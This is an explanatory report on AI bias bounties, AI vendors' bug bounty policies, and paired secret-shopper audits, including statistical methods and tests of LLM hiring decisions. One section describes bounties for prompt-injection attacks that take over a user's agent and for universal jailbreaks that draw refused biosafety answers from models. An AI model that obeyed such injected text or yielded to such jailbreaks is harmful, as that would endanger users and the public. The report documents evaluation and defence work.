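*The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes how judges scored the entries in Twitter's algorithmic bias bounty challenge. An entry earned more points for a harm that arose from natural images than for one that needed a doctored image. Stereotyping a group or leaving it out earned more than damage to someone's reputation or finances. The judges then raised the score if the harm was severe, likely or widespread, and if the entrant had demonstrated it well. In *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Twitter says this scoring system was the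 hardest part of the contest to design. It had to be precise enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover harms nobody had thought of.

More than 30 individuals and teams entered Twitter's bounty. The winner altered images of faces to see what raised the model's score, and found that it favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. The second-placed entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photographs, and the third showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. A member of Twitter's ethics team said it would have taken the company a year to find all these biases.

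Several entrants reported similar harms. An ordinary bug bounty discourages overlapping reports by paying only for the first, but in a contest they give the organiser some independent confirmation. For example, the second-placed entry supported the winner's finding about age.

Twitter said it would use the scoring system in its internal risk assessments. It was already abandoning this kind of cropping, so the contest can't show whether a company would fix a model it still needed. Twitter, now X, has not held another public bias bounty.

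Kayser-Bril objected that the algorithm was fairly unimportant and that anyone could already have tested it from a dummy account. The five prizes came to $7,000, about two weeks' pay for a software engineer, and some 25 entrants got nothing. Kayser-Bril contrasted this with an average of over $10,000 for a security bug, which looks high next to the roughly $1,150 that curl paid per vulnerability. Kayser-Bril's point about incentives is stronger. Companies have to disclose data breaches and may lose customers over them, but the people an algorithm treats unfairly often aren't customers. The same is true of the lender, because the applicants with most reason to complain are the ones it turned away.

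### What carries over from security

In a 2022 report, the Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that studies and campaigns against harms from AI, examined whether security bounties could be adapted to such harms. One of its examples involves software close to an AI decision system. The video-game company Rockstar Games extended its bounty to systematic errors in the software that flags players for cheating, so bounty hunters could report that it was flagging honest players.

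The League lists the choices an organiser must make, including who may take part, how much access they get, whether they are paid for their time or only for findings, and when they may publish. A lender could copy this list from security bounties, but not all of the usual answers would suit it. Security hunters keep a flaw secret at first so that attackers can't use it. If the lender's model undervalues the income of self-employed people, there may be no attacker to guard against, and secrecy would mainly protect the lender's reputation.

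The League also warns that a bounty is only one part of how a company handles security, and is of little use without staff who can assess reports and act on them. This applies to both fields. It adds that bounty platforms tend to favour the organisations that pay them, for example on whether a hunter may publish. The League wants bounties to recruit community advocates as well as programmers, and to pay them fairly.

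The report also criticised Twitter's scoring system for giving extra points for harms that affect many people, which discourages entrants from looking for harms to small groups, such as transgender people. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so other organisations couldn't see how the system worked in practice.

Few organisations have used bounties to look for bias in AI systems. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they found five bias bounty programmes, all American, and Twitter was the only company to have run one on its own AI tool. They searched only in English and could have missed some. Most winners had technical backgrounds, though most programmes were open to the public. Some programmes didn't ask entrants to find faults in a working system. In 2022, for instance, the non-profit Bias Buccaneers asked entrants to build a model that labelled faces by skin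 tone, perceived gender and age.

### The Pentagon's bounty

*FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")*, which the US Congress passed in December 2023, gave the Defense Department's AI office 180 days to develop a bug bounty for the general-purpose AI models it was bringing into its work. The law allowed the office to carry out the programme but explicitly did not require it to, so a plan alone would have met the obligation.

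The Pentagon opened a bounty for bias on 29 January 2024 and promised a second, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Participants chatted with an open-source language model about invented but plausible military tasks, looking for answers that favoured or disadvantaged a legally protected group, such as women or veterans. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings went on to a final round, and the prizes totalled $24,000.

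The winner, Keith Hoodlet, submitted 150 findings and describes the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, on the blog securingdev. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. When Hoodlet asked which companies' proposals should go forward and included details of their chief executives, the model regularly chose companies led by men with traditional English names.

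The organisers had no settled rules for deciding what was biased. They rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely". These included several answers that described women as likely to be caretakers at home. They rejected others because the client didn't see any bias in them, without saying why. Around a dozen findings had passed an initial check, but the organisers ruled them out after Hoodlet asked for a correction to their priority.

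Some of Hoodlet's evidence was also weaker than it looked. In one test, the model chose the same three people out of five ten times in a row. Hoodlet put the odds of this happening by chance at under 0.06 per cent, though if every trio were equally likely they would be about one in a billion. The result shows that the model wasn't choosing at random, but not that it was biased, because it would also choose the same three every time if they were the best qualified. To show bias, a tester needs a paired test, for example one that changes only a candidate's sex. Hoodlet moved towards this method as the contest went on.

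The department doesn't appear to have published how many findings it confirmed or what it did about them. It called the bounty "valuable" in its announcement of a later pilot in military medicine, republished in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the promised second bounty.

### A bounty without judges

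Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, propose to settle such disputes by calculation. A hunter submits a group g and a model h instead of describing a harm. The group is a rule that picks out certain cases, such as "self-employed applicants". The model must make better predictions for that group than the organisation's current model.

Let μ be the group's share of all cases, and let Δ be the fall in the group's error rate when h replaces the current model. The organisation chooses a minimum gain, ε, in advance and accepts the submission if μ × Δ is at least ε. If it accepts, the system then uses h for everyone in the group and keeps the current model for everyone else.

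Suppose the lender's model wrongly predicts whether a borrower will repay in 12 per cent of cases. Self-employed people make up 10 per cent of cases, and the model is wrong about 30 per cent of them. A hunter submits a model that is wrong about 20 per cent of them. Nothing changes for the other 90 per cent of cases, so the lender's total error falls by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, from 12 to 11 per cent. If ε is 0.01, the lender accepts the submission.

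Each submission the lender accepts lowers the total error by at least ε, and the error can't fall below zero. If the error starts at ℓ₀, the lender can therefore accept at most ℓ₀/ε submissions, which here is 0.12/0.01 = 12. An error rate can't start above 1, so no organisation can accept more than 1/ε submissions.

This also limits the cost. If the lender pays hunters $10,000 for every point they take off the total error, it will never pay more than $120,000.

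Asking for a better model also avoids rewarding hunters for finding errors that nobody could reduce. Globus-Harris and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that does badly on photographs in which something covers the face. If hunters only had to point out high error rates, the lender might pay a bounty for a group whose repayments no one can predict. The drawback is that an applicant who can see that the model treats self-employed people badly may not know how to build a better one. The researchers suggest software that would build the model for the hunter.

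#### Protecting earlier groups

Groups can overlap, so a later submission can undo an earlier one. Suppose the lender accepts the model for self-employed people and then accepts another for applicants under 25. Self-employed people under 25 now get their scores from the second model, which may be worse for them.

After every update, the algorithm therefore compares the current system with each earlier version on every group from an earlier submission. If an earlier version did better on one of these groups by a large enough margin, the system goes back to using that version for the group. The algorithm repeats the comparison until it finds no more such cases. Each repair also lowers the total error, so repairs count towards the limit on updates.

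The protection guarantees only that a group's error will stay within ε/μ of the lowest level it has reached. For the lender's self-employed applicants, that is 0.01/0.10, or ten percentage points. Their error could therefore rise from 20 per cent back to 30 per cent, undoing the whole improvement, without breaking the guarantee. A smaller ε would protect them better but require far more data.

Submissions that reduce errors for a small group also have trouble getting accepted. If a group makes up 1 per cent of cases and its error rate falls from 60 to 20 per cent, the overall error rate falls by only 0.4 of a percentage point, and the lender rejects the submission. The League criticised Twitter's scoring system for the same kind of bias against small groups.

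#### Why hunters must not see the test data

The lender has to measure gains on cases that the hunters haven't seen. Otherwise a hunter could list the 100 cases that the current model gets wrong, call them a group, and submit a model that has memorised the right answers. The measured error for that group would fall from 100 per cent to zero, but the new model would be no help with next month's applicants.

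The safest method is to use fresh data for every submission. Suppose the lender sets aside 5,000 new cases, 500 of them self-employed. The hunter's model corrects 75 of the old model's errors in that group and makes 25 new ones. The net gain is 50 cases in 5,000, or one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.4 points. That is precise enough to be useful, but with hundreds of submissions the lender would soon run out of fresh data.

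Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that an organisation can safely reuse the same hidden cases many times if it tells hunters only whether it accepts or rejects each submission. Nearly all submissions will be rejected, so hunters learn very little about the hidden cases from these answers. To allow for sampling error, the organisation accepts a submission if its measured gain is at least three-quarters of ε. With enough hidden cases, it is very likely that every accepted submission has a true gain of at least ε/2 and every rejected one has a true gain below ε. Because an accepted gain may be as small as ε/2, the limit on the number of updates rises from 1/ε to 2/ε.

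The number of hidden cases needed is 65 × ln(2U/δ) / ε³, where U is the number of submissions and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Going from a thousand submissions to a million requires only about 65 per cent more data, but ε has a much larger effect. With 1,000 submissions, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an ε of 0.01, the lender would need about 690 million cases, but it gets only 50,000 applications a year. The formula is conservative because it has to cover the worst case, and the researchers mention a more complicated method that would reduce the figure about tenfold. In experiments on US census data, they used hidden sets of between about 4,400 and 39,000 people. A lender could use sets of that size, but it would be relying on experience rather than on the proof.

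#### The trial with students

The researchers tried a simplified version with 83 students in 36 teams. The best teams combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine, and outperformed teams that relied on automation alone. AI tools have improved much since 2022, so that result may no longer hold.

One of the most successful teams made 15 updates and reduced its model's total error from 28.0 to 16.7 per cent. The first two updates, which gave men and women separate models, produced all but 0.3 percentage points of that improvement. The students could see their results on the hidden cases whether or not their submission was accepted, so some of the small gains from the other 13 updates may not have been real. Rules against sex discrimination may also prevent the lender from using the first two updates, because they score men and women with different models.

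#### What the algorithm cannot catch

The algorithm needs cases with known outcomes, and the lender has none for the people it refused. If the lender has wrongly refused most self-employed applicants for years, the model may still look accurate for the few who were approved. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't correct for unrepresentative data or useful information that nobody collected. But if many hunters try and fail to improve the predictions for a group, that may be a sign that the lender needs better data about that group.

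Hunters also need data to build their models, but loan records are private. The lender would have to remove identifying details or let hunters work on its computers.

Finally, everyone has to agree on how to measure error. A lender may lose $5,000 when a borrower defaults but only $200 in interest when it refuses someone who would have repaid. If the lender weights errors by these amounts, hunters will earn most by finding likely defaulters. The applicants it wrongly refuses might prefer different weights. The algorithm also doesn't try to make error rates equal. If nobody could improve the predictions for either of two districts, it might leave one with twice the error rate of the other, which critics might call unfair.

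### What AI companies pay for

AI companies now run bounties for unsafe behaviour, but mostly for behaviour that an attacker could exploit. OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, attacks in which hidden text takes control of a user's agent, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways around account restrictions, but it excludes jailbreaks.

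None of the listed categories covers a wrong or unfair decision about a person. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they directly harm users and have a clear, specific remedy. A report that ChatGPT ranks women's CVs lower than men's might meet the first condition, but the second would be hard to meet.

Hidden-text attacks must work at least half the time to qualify. This rule makes reports easier to check but excludes some serious attacks. An attack that works only 10 per cent of the time will probably succeed at least once in 20 independent attempts.

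OpenAI runs private bounty programmes for some jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a fixed set of biosafety questions it should refuse. OpenAI avoids the disputes Hoodlet faced by defining success in advance, but outsiders can't tell how many people tried and failed unless the company publishes the figures.

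Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, tracked how other companies' policies treated AI flaws up to August 2025. Anthropic invited reports about the safety of its Claude models and had expanded its bounty to cover weaknesses in the models' safeguards. Google had a separate programme for abuse, accepted reports of ways to steal its models, and rejected jailbreaks that affected only the user's own session. Microsoft published a table for rating the severity of AI flaws, including inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output.

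These programmes were more welcoming than most, but the policies Piao and colleagues quote deal mainly with attacks and misuse, rather than errors such as a model wrongly summarising a borrower's file. One exception was Skyscanner, a travel-search company, which gave bounty hunters an example query for testing its AI for bias.

### Why vendors leave out wrong answers

Piao and colleagues studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no public way to report a flaw, 40 per cent paid for reports, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their policies. The table shows how often policies included or excluded some common problems. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, and a hallucination is a false statement a model makes up.

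| Problem | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a company's model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and a company may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't list. The maker of the programming tool Cursor, for example, fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. The study also covered companies that sell AI, not the lenders and employers who use it to make decisions.

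Even so, the policies don't match the harms that people report. Piao and colleagues examined about 320 public incidents involving companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, since a misleading chatbot attracts more attention than a security hole that a company quietly repairs.

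The most common reason for excluding a problem was that it had no demonstrable impact on security, followed by the argument that the model was behaving as expected. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is a reasonable argument when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude to them, but it doesn't apply to an AI decision system, where the person who types the request is often not the person harmed. If a loan officer asks for a summary and the model invents a missed payment, the applicant loses the loan.

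Five companies said that some problems were hard to reproduce. The winner of a contest at the DEF CON hacker conference describes one way to deal with this in an account for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In the hardest category, participants had to collect hundreds of samples and show that the model had a statistically significant tendency to misbehave. The organisers also required reports in English because the judges had trouble with languages such as Japanese and Korean. That made judging easier but would have made biases in other languages harder to report.

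Reports of flaws in a model can be useful even if nobody knows how to fix them. A lender that learns its model invents missed payments in one summary out of 50, for example, could stop using the summaries. OpenAI said that flaws in a model are unsuitable for a bug bounty because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google said that it might be impossible to prevent jailbreaks completely. These are good reasons not to promise hunters a quick repair, but companies can still act on the reports.

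## How does a secret-shopper test work, and what has it shown in ordinary services?

In a secret-shopper test, the organiser chooses the cases, whereas in a bug bounty the hunters choose what to try. Researchers and auditors used secret-shopper tests on landlords, employers, clinics and public agencies long before anyone used them on AI models.

### Designing a test

The organiser first needs a standard for how the tester's case should be handled. Medical researchers can often set a clear one before the first visit. They train people, called "standardised patients", to describe the same illness in the same way to every doctor. In one case from *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research*, the patient reports having had a cough and fever for two to three weeks, and the doctor should suspect tuberculosis. The doctor passes by ordering a chest X-ray or a sputum test, or by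 referring the patient.

The tester also needs an identity that passes routine checks. If the lender's software looks up an invented applicant and finds no credit history, it may refuse the loan for that reason. The test would then show only how the lender treats people without a credit history.

A script sets out what the tester says and what to do if something unexpected happens. Staff at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, applied for health insurance under invented names. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, told Congress that they tried to act as an ordinary consumer would, so they phoned when the website instructed them to.

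The organiser should decide at random which tester goes to which branch, and who goes first. If the white tester always visits the landlord in the morning and the Black tester in the afternoon, some flats will be gone before the Black tester arrives, and the results will look like discrimination.

Testers need a form that leaves little to opinion. Zabar, Hanley and colleagues (2014), in *Unannounced standardized patients*, trained disguised patients to rate care on specific behaviours. "Did the assistant check your date of birth?" is easier to answer consistently than "Was the assistant careful?" The patients assessed the doctor, the medical assistants and how easy it was to find their way around the clinic. Testers can also notice things the organisation's files leave out. Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback*, sent disguised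 patients to practices in New Jersey, partly to check how accurately the medical notes recorded the visit. Of the 64 providers there, 59 volunteered, so they presumably knew that a tester might come, but not which patient it would be.

Whoever scores the results should not know which group a tester belonged to. At the lender, an assistant could remove the names from its replies before a scorer reads them. It is harder to keep testers from knowing the purpose of the test. In a prominent set of job-interview tests, the Urban Institute's trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States". The economists Heckman and Siegelman objected that this could lead testers to behave in ways that produced the expected result, according to Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*. Many researchers now send written applications instead.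 In this design, called a correspondence study, there is no live tester who could influence the outcome.

### Sending in forbidden cases

A compliance test submits a case that the rules forbid and checks whether the service accepts it. A single acceptance proves a breach. A paired test, which checks whether equivalent applicants receive equal treatment, needs many pairs, because neither approval nor refusal is wrong in itself. Neither test can show that a lender makes good lending decisions, because a lender that refused everybody would pass both.

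GAO ran compliance tests on the federal Marketplace, where people in more than half of US states can buy subsidised health insurance. In October 2024 its auditors applied under four invented names, using some Social Security numbers that had never been issued. All four applicants received cover for November and December, with subsidies totalling about $2,350 a month. For 2025 the auditors created 20 applicants, and the Marketplace approved 19. The auditors dropped the other application when their broker stopped replying. The Marketplace later cancelled one policy because the applicant had not proved citizenship. The remaining 18 applicants were still covered in September 2025, at a cost of over $10,000 a month.

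The Marketplace approved all 19 of the 2025 applications that the auditors pursued to the end. If these had been a random sample of invented applications, the auditors could have been 95 per cent confident that at least 85 per cent of such applications would succeed. But they designed the cases themselves, and Bagdoyan warns that the results can't be generalised to everyone enrolled.

A random sample of invented applications would not have solved that problem, because the test measures how easily a fake applicant gets approved, not how many fake applicants there are. Even if the Marketplace approved every invented application in the test, the number of fake applicants outside the test could be small or large.

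The auditors separately checked real enrolments for signs of fraud and found over 29,000 Social Security numbers that had each received more than a year's worth of subsidised cover in 2023, about 0.21 per cent of the numbers that received the subsidy. One number accounted for more than 71 years of cover across over 125 policies. Some of the duplicates could be typing errors. Officials said they deliberately let people enrol with a number already in use, so that victims of identity theft can still get insurance. A stricter rule would stop some fake applicants but also shut out some genuine ones, and a test that uses only fake applicants can't measure that harm.

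### How far software made the approvals

Software caught some of the fakes, so these results are not simply failures of automated decision-making. The Marketplace uses an automated system called the Data Services Hub to compare applications with government records. Both of the testers who applied directly online in 2024 failed the online identity check at first, but got through after sending false documents. The other two applied by telephone through brokers, whose systems flagged the Social Security numbers as unverified. The brokers then submitted the applications anyway with help from the Marketplace's call centre.

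The record-matching system failed to trigger a request for proof of citizenship or income from one applicant. Another applicant received a notice that documents had confirmed their income, although the auditors had sent none. It isn't clear whether software or staff caused that mistake. The deadlines for sending documents also fell after the end of the year, so the auditors had two months of cover before they had to prove anything.

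The route through the call centre is the most useful finding for anyone validating a system that combines software and staff. The government had just begun to block brokers' applications that lacked a verifiable Social Security number, and testing the software alone would have shown that the block worked. The auditors found this route around it only because they went through the whole process as a customer would.

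GAO's *Health Insurance Marketplaces* (July 2026) still described the covert tests as ongoing and their results as preliminary. It reported that call-centre staff confirmed a customer's identity with details such as name, address and date of birth, which may be publicly available. GAO recommended stronger checks, such as one-time passcodes, and the health department agreed. A passcode would make it harder for a broker to switch a real customer's policy without permission, but it would do less to stop someone from enrolling an invented customer, because that person can supply a working phone number.

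### Analysing 400 pairs

Suppose testers send the lender 400 pairs of applications. The two applicants in each pair have equivalent finances, but applicant A has a name common in the majority population and applicant B has a name common in a minority group.

| | B accepted | B refused |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 180 | 40 |
| A refused | 20 | 160 |

The lender accepted 220 of the A applicants (55 per cent) and 200 of the B applicants (50 per cent), a gap of 5 percentage points. To judge whether this could be chance, testers can ignore the 340 pairs in which both applicants had the same result, because those pairs favour neither. In each of the other 60 pairs, the lender accepted only one applicant. If it treats A and B alike, that applicant is equally likely to be A or B. We would therefore expect about 30 pairs to favour each, but 40 favoured A and 20 favoured B.

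McNemar's test measures how surprising that is. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum, which gives (40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400/60, or about 6.7. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time, and a value of 6.7 or more about 1 per cent.

The 340 matching pairs still affect the size of the gap. With 3,400 of them, McNemar's statistic would be the same, but the gap would be only 0.6 points. If b pairs favour A and c pairs favour B, out of n pairs in all, the gap is (b − c)/n and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. Here the standard error is √59/400, or 1.9 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1 to 9 points.

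An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from 400 A applicants and 400 unrelated B applicants would get an interval from about −2 to 12 points and could not rule out equal treatment. Pairing narrows the interval because it removes much of the variation between branches and between strong and weak applications. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points, testers would need about 470 pairs like these, or nearly 1,600 applicants of each kind without pairing.

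One pair is very weak evidence, because a fair lender that was just as inconsistent would still accept only A in about 30 of the 400 pairs. Testers can measure this inconsistency by sending pairs in which both applicants are A.

The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If one officer handled 30 of the 40 pairs that favoured A, the testers would have strong evidence about that officer and much weaker evidence about the rest of the lender. The net gap can also hide problems, because it will be close to zero if half of the branches favour A and the other half favour B equally strongly.

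### When matched applications mislead

Heckman and Siegelman argued in 1993 that a paired test can show a gap where there is no discrimination. This can happen if hidden qualities vary more widely in one group than in the other, even when the two groups have equally good visible and hidden qualities on average.

Neumark explains their argument using job applications. In simplified form, an employer interviews an applicant if βX + U + γ is above a threshold, c. X is the quality shown on the CV, β is how much the employer values it, and U is everything the CV leaves out. For minority applicants, γ is a penalty that is negative if the employer discriminates and zero otherwise.

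Suppose the threshold is 60 points and the testers send CVs worth 50. Hidden qualities average zero in both groups and follow a normal distribution, but their standard deviation is 12.5 points in the majority and 10 in the minority. Employers apply no penalty to either group. An applicant needs more than 10 hidden points to pass the threshold, and 21 per cent of the majority have that many, compared with 16 per cent of the minority. These are also the interview rates in the model, so the testers report a gap of 5 percentage points.

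If the testers send CVs worth 70 points instead, applicants fall short only if their hidden qualities score below −10. The interview rates are then 79 per cent for the majority and 84 per cent for the minority. The same employers seem to favour the minority, just because the testers wrote better CVs. The test can also miss real discrimination. If employers took 2 points off every minority applicant with a 70-point CV, both groups would have an interview rate of 79 per cent.

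An employer who judges applicants by how much their group varies is arguably still discriminating. Neumark accepts a similar point about averages. US rules forbid employers to make assumptions about racial differences in qualities they can't observe, so a gap caused by assuming a lower average still counts as discrimination. But when the gap comes from differences in variation, its direction depends on which CVs the testers chose, so a result from 50-point CVs could be the opposite of what stronger applicants experience.

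Neumark's correction requires testers to send applications of different quality. In the example without a penalty, improving the CV from 50 to 70 points raises the majority's interview rate from 21 to 79 per cent and the minority's from 16 to 84 per cent. On a normal distribution, those rises equal 1.6 and 2.0 standard deviations. The same 20 points made more difference to the minority, so hidden qualities must vary less in that group, and their spread is 1.6/2.0, or 80 per cent, of the majority's. Both groups would reach an interview rate of 50 per cent with a CV worth 60 points, so the penalty is zero. With a penalty of 2 points, the minority would need a CV worth 62 points to reach the same rate.

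The correction assumes that employers use a threshold, that hidden qualities follow a normal distribution, and that a better CV improves an employer's opinion of an applicant by the same amount in either group. The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. If employers give minority applicants less credit for a degree, that is discrimination, but the correction would count it as a difference in the spread of hidden qualities. Testers can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications, since each should give the same estimate of the spread if the assumption holds.

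The lender's testers could follow this advice with the same 400 pairs by giving some pairs weak finances, some average and some strong, instead of making every applicant average.

### What housing tests found

Neumark and Rich applied the correction to earlier research in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination*. Since 2000, more than 80 field experiments in 23 countries had tested for discrimination in jobs and housing, and nearly all had found it. Only ten had the data needed for the correction. The four housing studies still showed discrimination after it was applied. In the six job studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, became statistically insignificant or changed direction.

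A statistically insignificant result doesn't show that employers were fair, because the correction estimates an additional quantity from the same data, which can make the answer less precise. Still, the result is a good reason to trust the housing findings more than the job findings.

In 2009, an American test by Ewens, Tomlin and Wang used single enquiries with names that suggested the sender's race, whereas the national US study of 1977 used pairs of testers. The researchers also varied what the message said about smoking and credit rating. About 50 per cent of enquiries with white-sounding names received a positive reply, and the rate for Black-sounding names was 9 percentage points lower, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 13 points. Neumark and Rich give comparable figures, before the correction, for all four housing studies.

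| Country and year of test | Minority | Positive replies to majority | Gap for minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, 2008 | Arab or Muslim | 51% | −17 points |
| Spain, 2009 | Moroccan | 59% | −13 points |
| United States, 2009 | Black | 50% | −9 points |
| Sweden, 2010–11 | Arab | 39% | −13 points |

Only the Spanish researchers sent matched pairs of enquiries. A landlord is less likely to become suspicious of a single enquiry than of two similar ones, but researchers who send only one have to compare different landlords and need a larger sample.

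The American result is hard to dismiss partly because of its reply rates. In Neumark's model, a majority rate of 50 per cent means that a typical application is right at the threshold. Half of the applicants will then pass however widely their hidden qualities vary, so a difference in spread alone can't produce a 9-point gap. A difference in spread could explain a gap much more easily in a job test with low reply rates. If employers answered 10 per cent of majority applicants and 7 per cent of minority applicants, a spread only 13 per cent smaller among minority applicants would account for the whole gap. These calculations are rough because real studies mix strong and weak applications.

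A positive reply is only the first step in finding a home, so these studies also can't show what landlords would have done at the viewing or when they chose a tenant.

### Does it matter whether staff know?

Secret testing requires deception, so organisers need to know whether it finds anything an open inspection would miss. A Danish trial suggests that surprise may add little. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, invited all 30 public hospitals in Denmark to take part, and 23 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced inspections and 11 to announced ones. Every hospital received a date for its managers to meet the inspectors, and expected the inspection in the two days before that meeting. The inspectors arrived about three months early at the hospitals in the unannounced group.

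Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators of how well hospitals followed accreditation standards. Hospitals fully met the standard in 96.0 per cent of ratings at unannounced inspections and 96.5 per cent at announced ones. Unannounced inspections scored an estimated 0.6 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher.

The researchers had expected surprise inspections to double the failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent. The interval rules out an increase that large, but not a smaller one that would still matter. The announced inspections found failures in 3.5 per cent of ratings, so another 2.5 points would mean about 70 per cent more failures. Ratings within a hospital were also much more alike than the researchers had assumed, with a correlation of 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the 16,202 ratings held less independent information than planned.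 The analysis allowed for this by resampling whole hospitals, but there were only 23.

The trial may also have removed hospitals' main reason to behave differently when they expected an inspection, because the results were not public and could not affect accreditation. Managers therefore had no formal incentive to prepare, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen not to. If no hospital prepared, an early visit would not reveal problems that an expected one would miss.

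In their plan for the Danish trial, *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys*, Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues (2015) report that an Australian study found lower ratings when inspectors gave only short notice. The study compared each organisation's short-notice inspection with its previous announced one, so changes over time could explain some of the difference. After a further trial in 2017, Australia made short-notice inspections compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*. That policy could make sense even if surprise uncovers no additional faults, because it may encourage hospitals to meet the standards all year, an effect the Danish trial didn't test for.

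Disguised patients have found much larger differences. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* describes studies in China and Delhi in which researchers sent disguised patients with symptoms of tuberculosis to healthcare providers, then some weeks later openly asked the same providers how they would treat a hypothetical patient with the same symptoms. In China, the share who chose a chest X-ray or sputum test was 47 percentage points higher in the open exercise than with the disguised patients. In Delhi it was 62 points higher. The providers also gave the disguised patients more unnecessary medicines than they later said they would. Researchers call this difference between what providers know and what they do the "know-do gap".

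One likely reason for the contrast with Denmark is that the Danish staff knew when someone was checking their work. The inspectors hid only the date of their visit, so once they arrived, a nurse could take more care over a patient's identity, with or without three months' warning. The providers in China and Delhi had no reason to think that anyone was assessing them. The Danish hospitals also scored about 96 per cent, which left little room for announced inspections to produce better results.

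But the open and secret tests in the tuberculosis studies differed in more than secrecy. *Tuberculosis detection and the challenges of integrated care in rural China* explains that in the open exercise, researchers told providers that the patient would answer any questions and follow any instructions. Real patients may object to the cost of an X-ray, and other patients may be waiting outside. Some providers may have known the right thing to do but expected a real patient to refuse.

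*The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia* compared observations of providers treating sick children with the providers' answers about a hypothetical case. It found a gap between knowledge and practice without using disguised patients, which is another reason to doubt that secrecy fully explains such gaps. The comparison was rough, because the hypothetical child had a worsening fever while the real children had many different symptoms.

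A cleaner experiment would send the same trained patient to every doctor and tell a random half of the doctors, at the start of the appointment, that the patient was an actor. Any difference beyond chance would then come from knowing about the test. The lender could do the same with its loan officers by labelling a random half of its invented applications as tests. If officers spotted 90 per cent of the false payslips in the labelled applications and 50 per cent in the unlabelled ones, the lender would know that its open audits had been overstating how well officers check ordinary applications.

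## What do invented applicants reveal about automated decisions?

Testers with direct access to a credit model can send it the same file a thousand times, changing a single detail each time. A loan officer would notice if the same person applied fifty times in a week, but a model doesn't detect repeat applications unless someone builds that in.

### What changes when software decides

Testing with invented applicants is much cheaper when a model makes the decisions. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) copied the design of a field experiment in which the economists Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. Gao and colleagues sent theirs to 14 language models instead, and collected over 670,000 decisions for the race comparison alone.

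A single pair also proves more about software than about a loan officer. If software always gives the same answer to the same file, and it accepts one applicant but refuses another who differs only in name, the name caused the difference. This doesn't prove racial bias, because a model may react to any small change in the text. Gao and colleagues set their models to answer as consistently as possible. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, treated the two names differently in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Testers can measure how much of this is general oversensitivity by swapping one white-sounding name for another.

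Other software can give different answers about the same applicant. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, had language models rate applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. In preliminary trials described in the supplemental material, ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point. If that is the standard deviation, testers need about 200 ratings of each version of a file to distinguish a gap of 0.1 points from noise. Collecting that many ratings is practical with software, though it wouldn't be with a loan officer.

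Testers can also look for the point at which a decision changes. They could raise the income on a borderline application by $100 at a time until the lender's model approves it, then repeat the test under another name. If the first name needs an income of $31,000 and the second needs $32,500, the change of name has the same effect on the decision as a $1,500 difference in annual income.

Live services can be hard to test with invented applicants. A lender may check names against a credit agency and limit the number of applications from one phone. After the twentieth application, its fraud filter may start refusing everything, and the testers would be measuring the filter instead of the lending decision. If a service personalises its offers, two invented customers stop being alike as soon as they click on different things. Some services also take real effort to apply to. *Algorithmic Monocultures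 in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by having them play 12 or 16 online games. The company kept each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so an invented applicant who played badly would have had to wait almost a year to try again.

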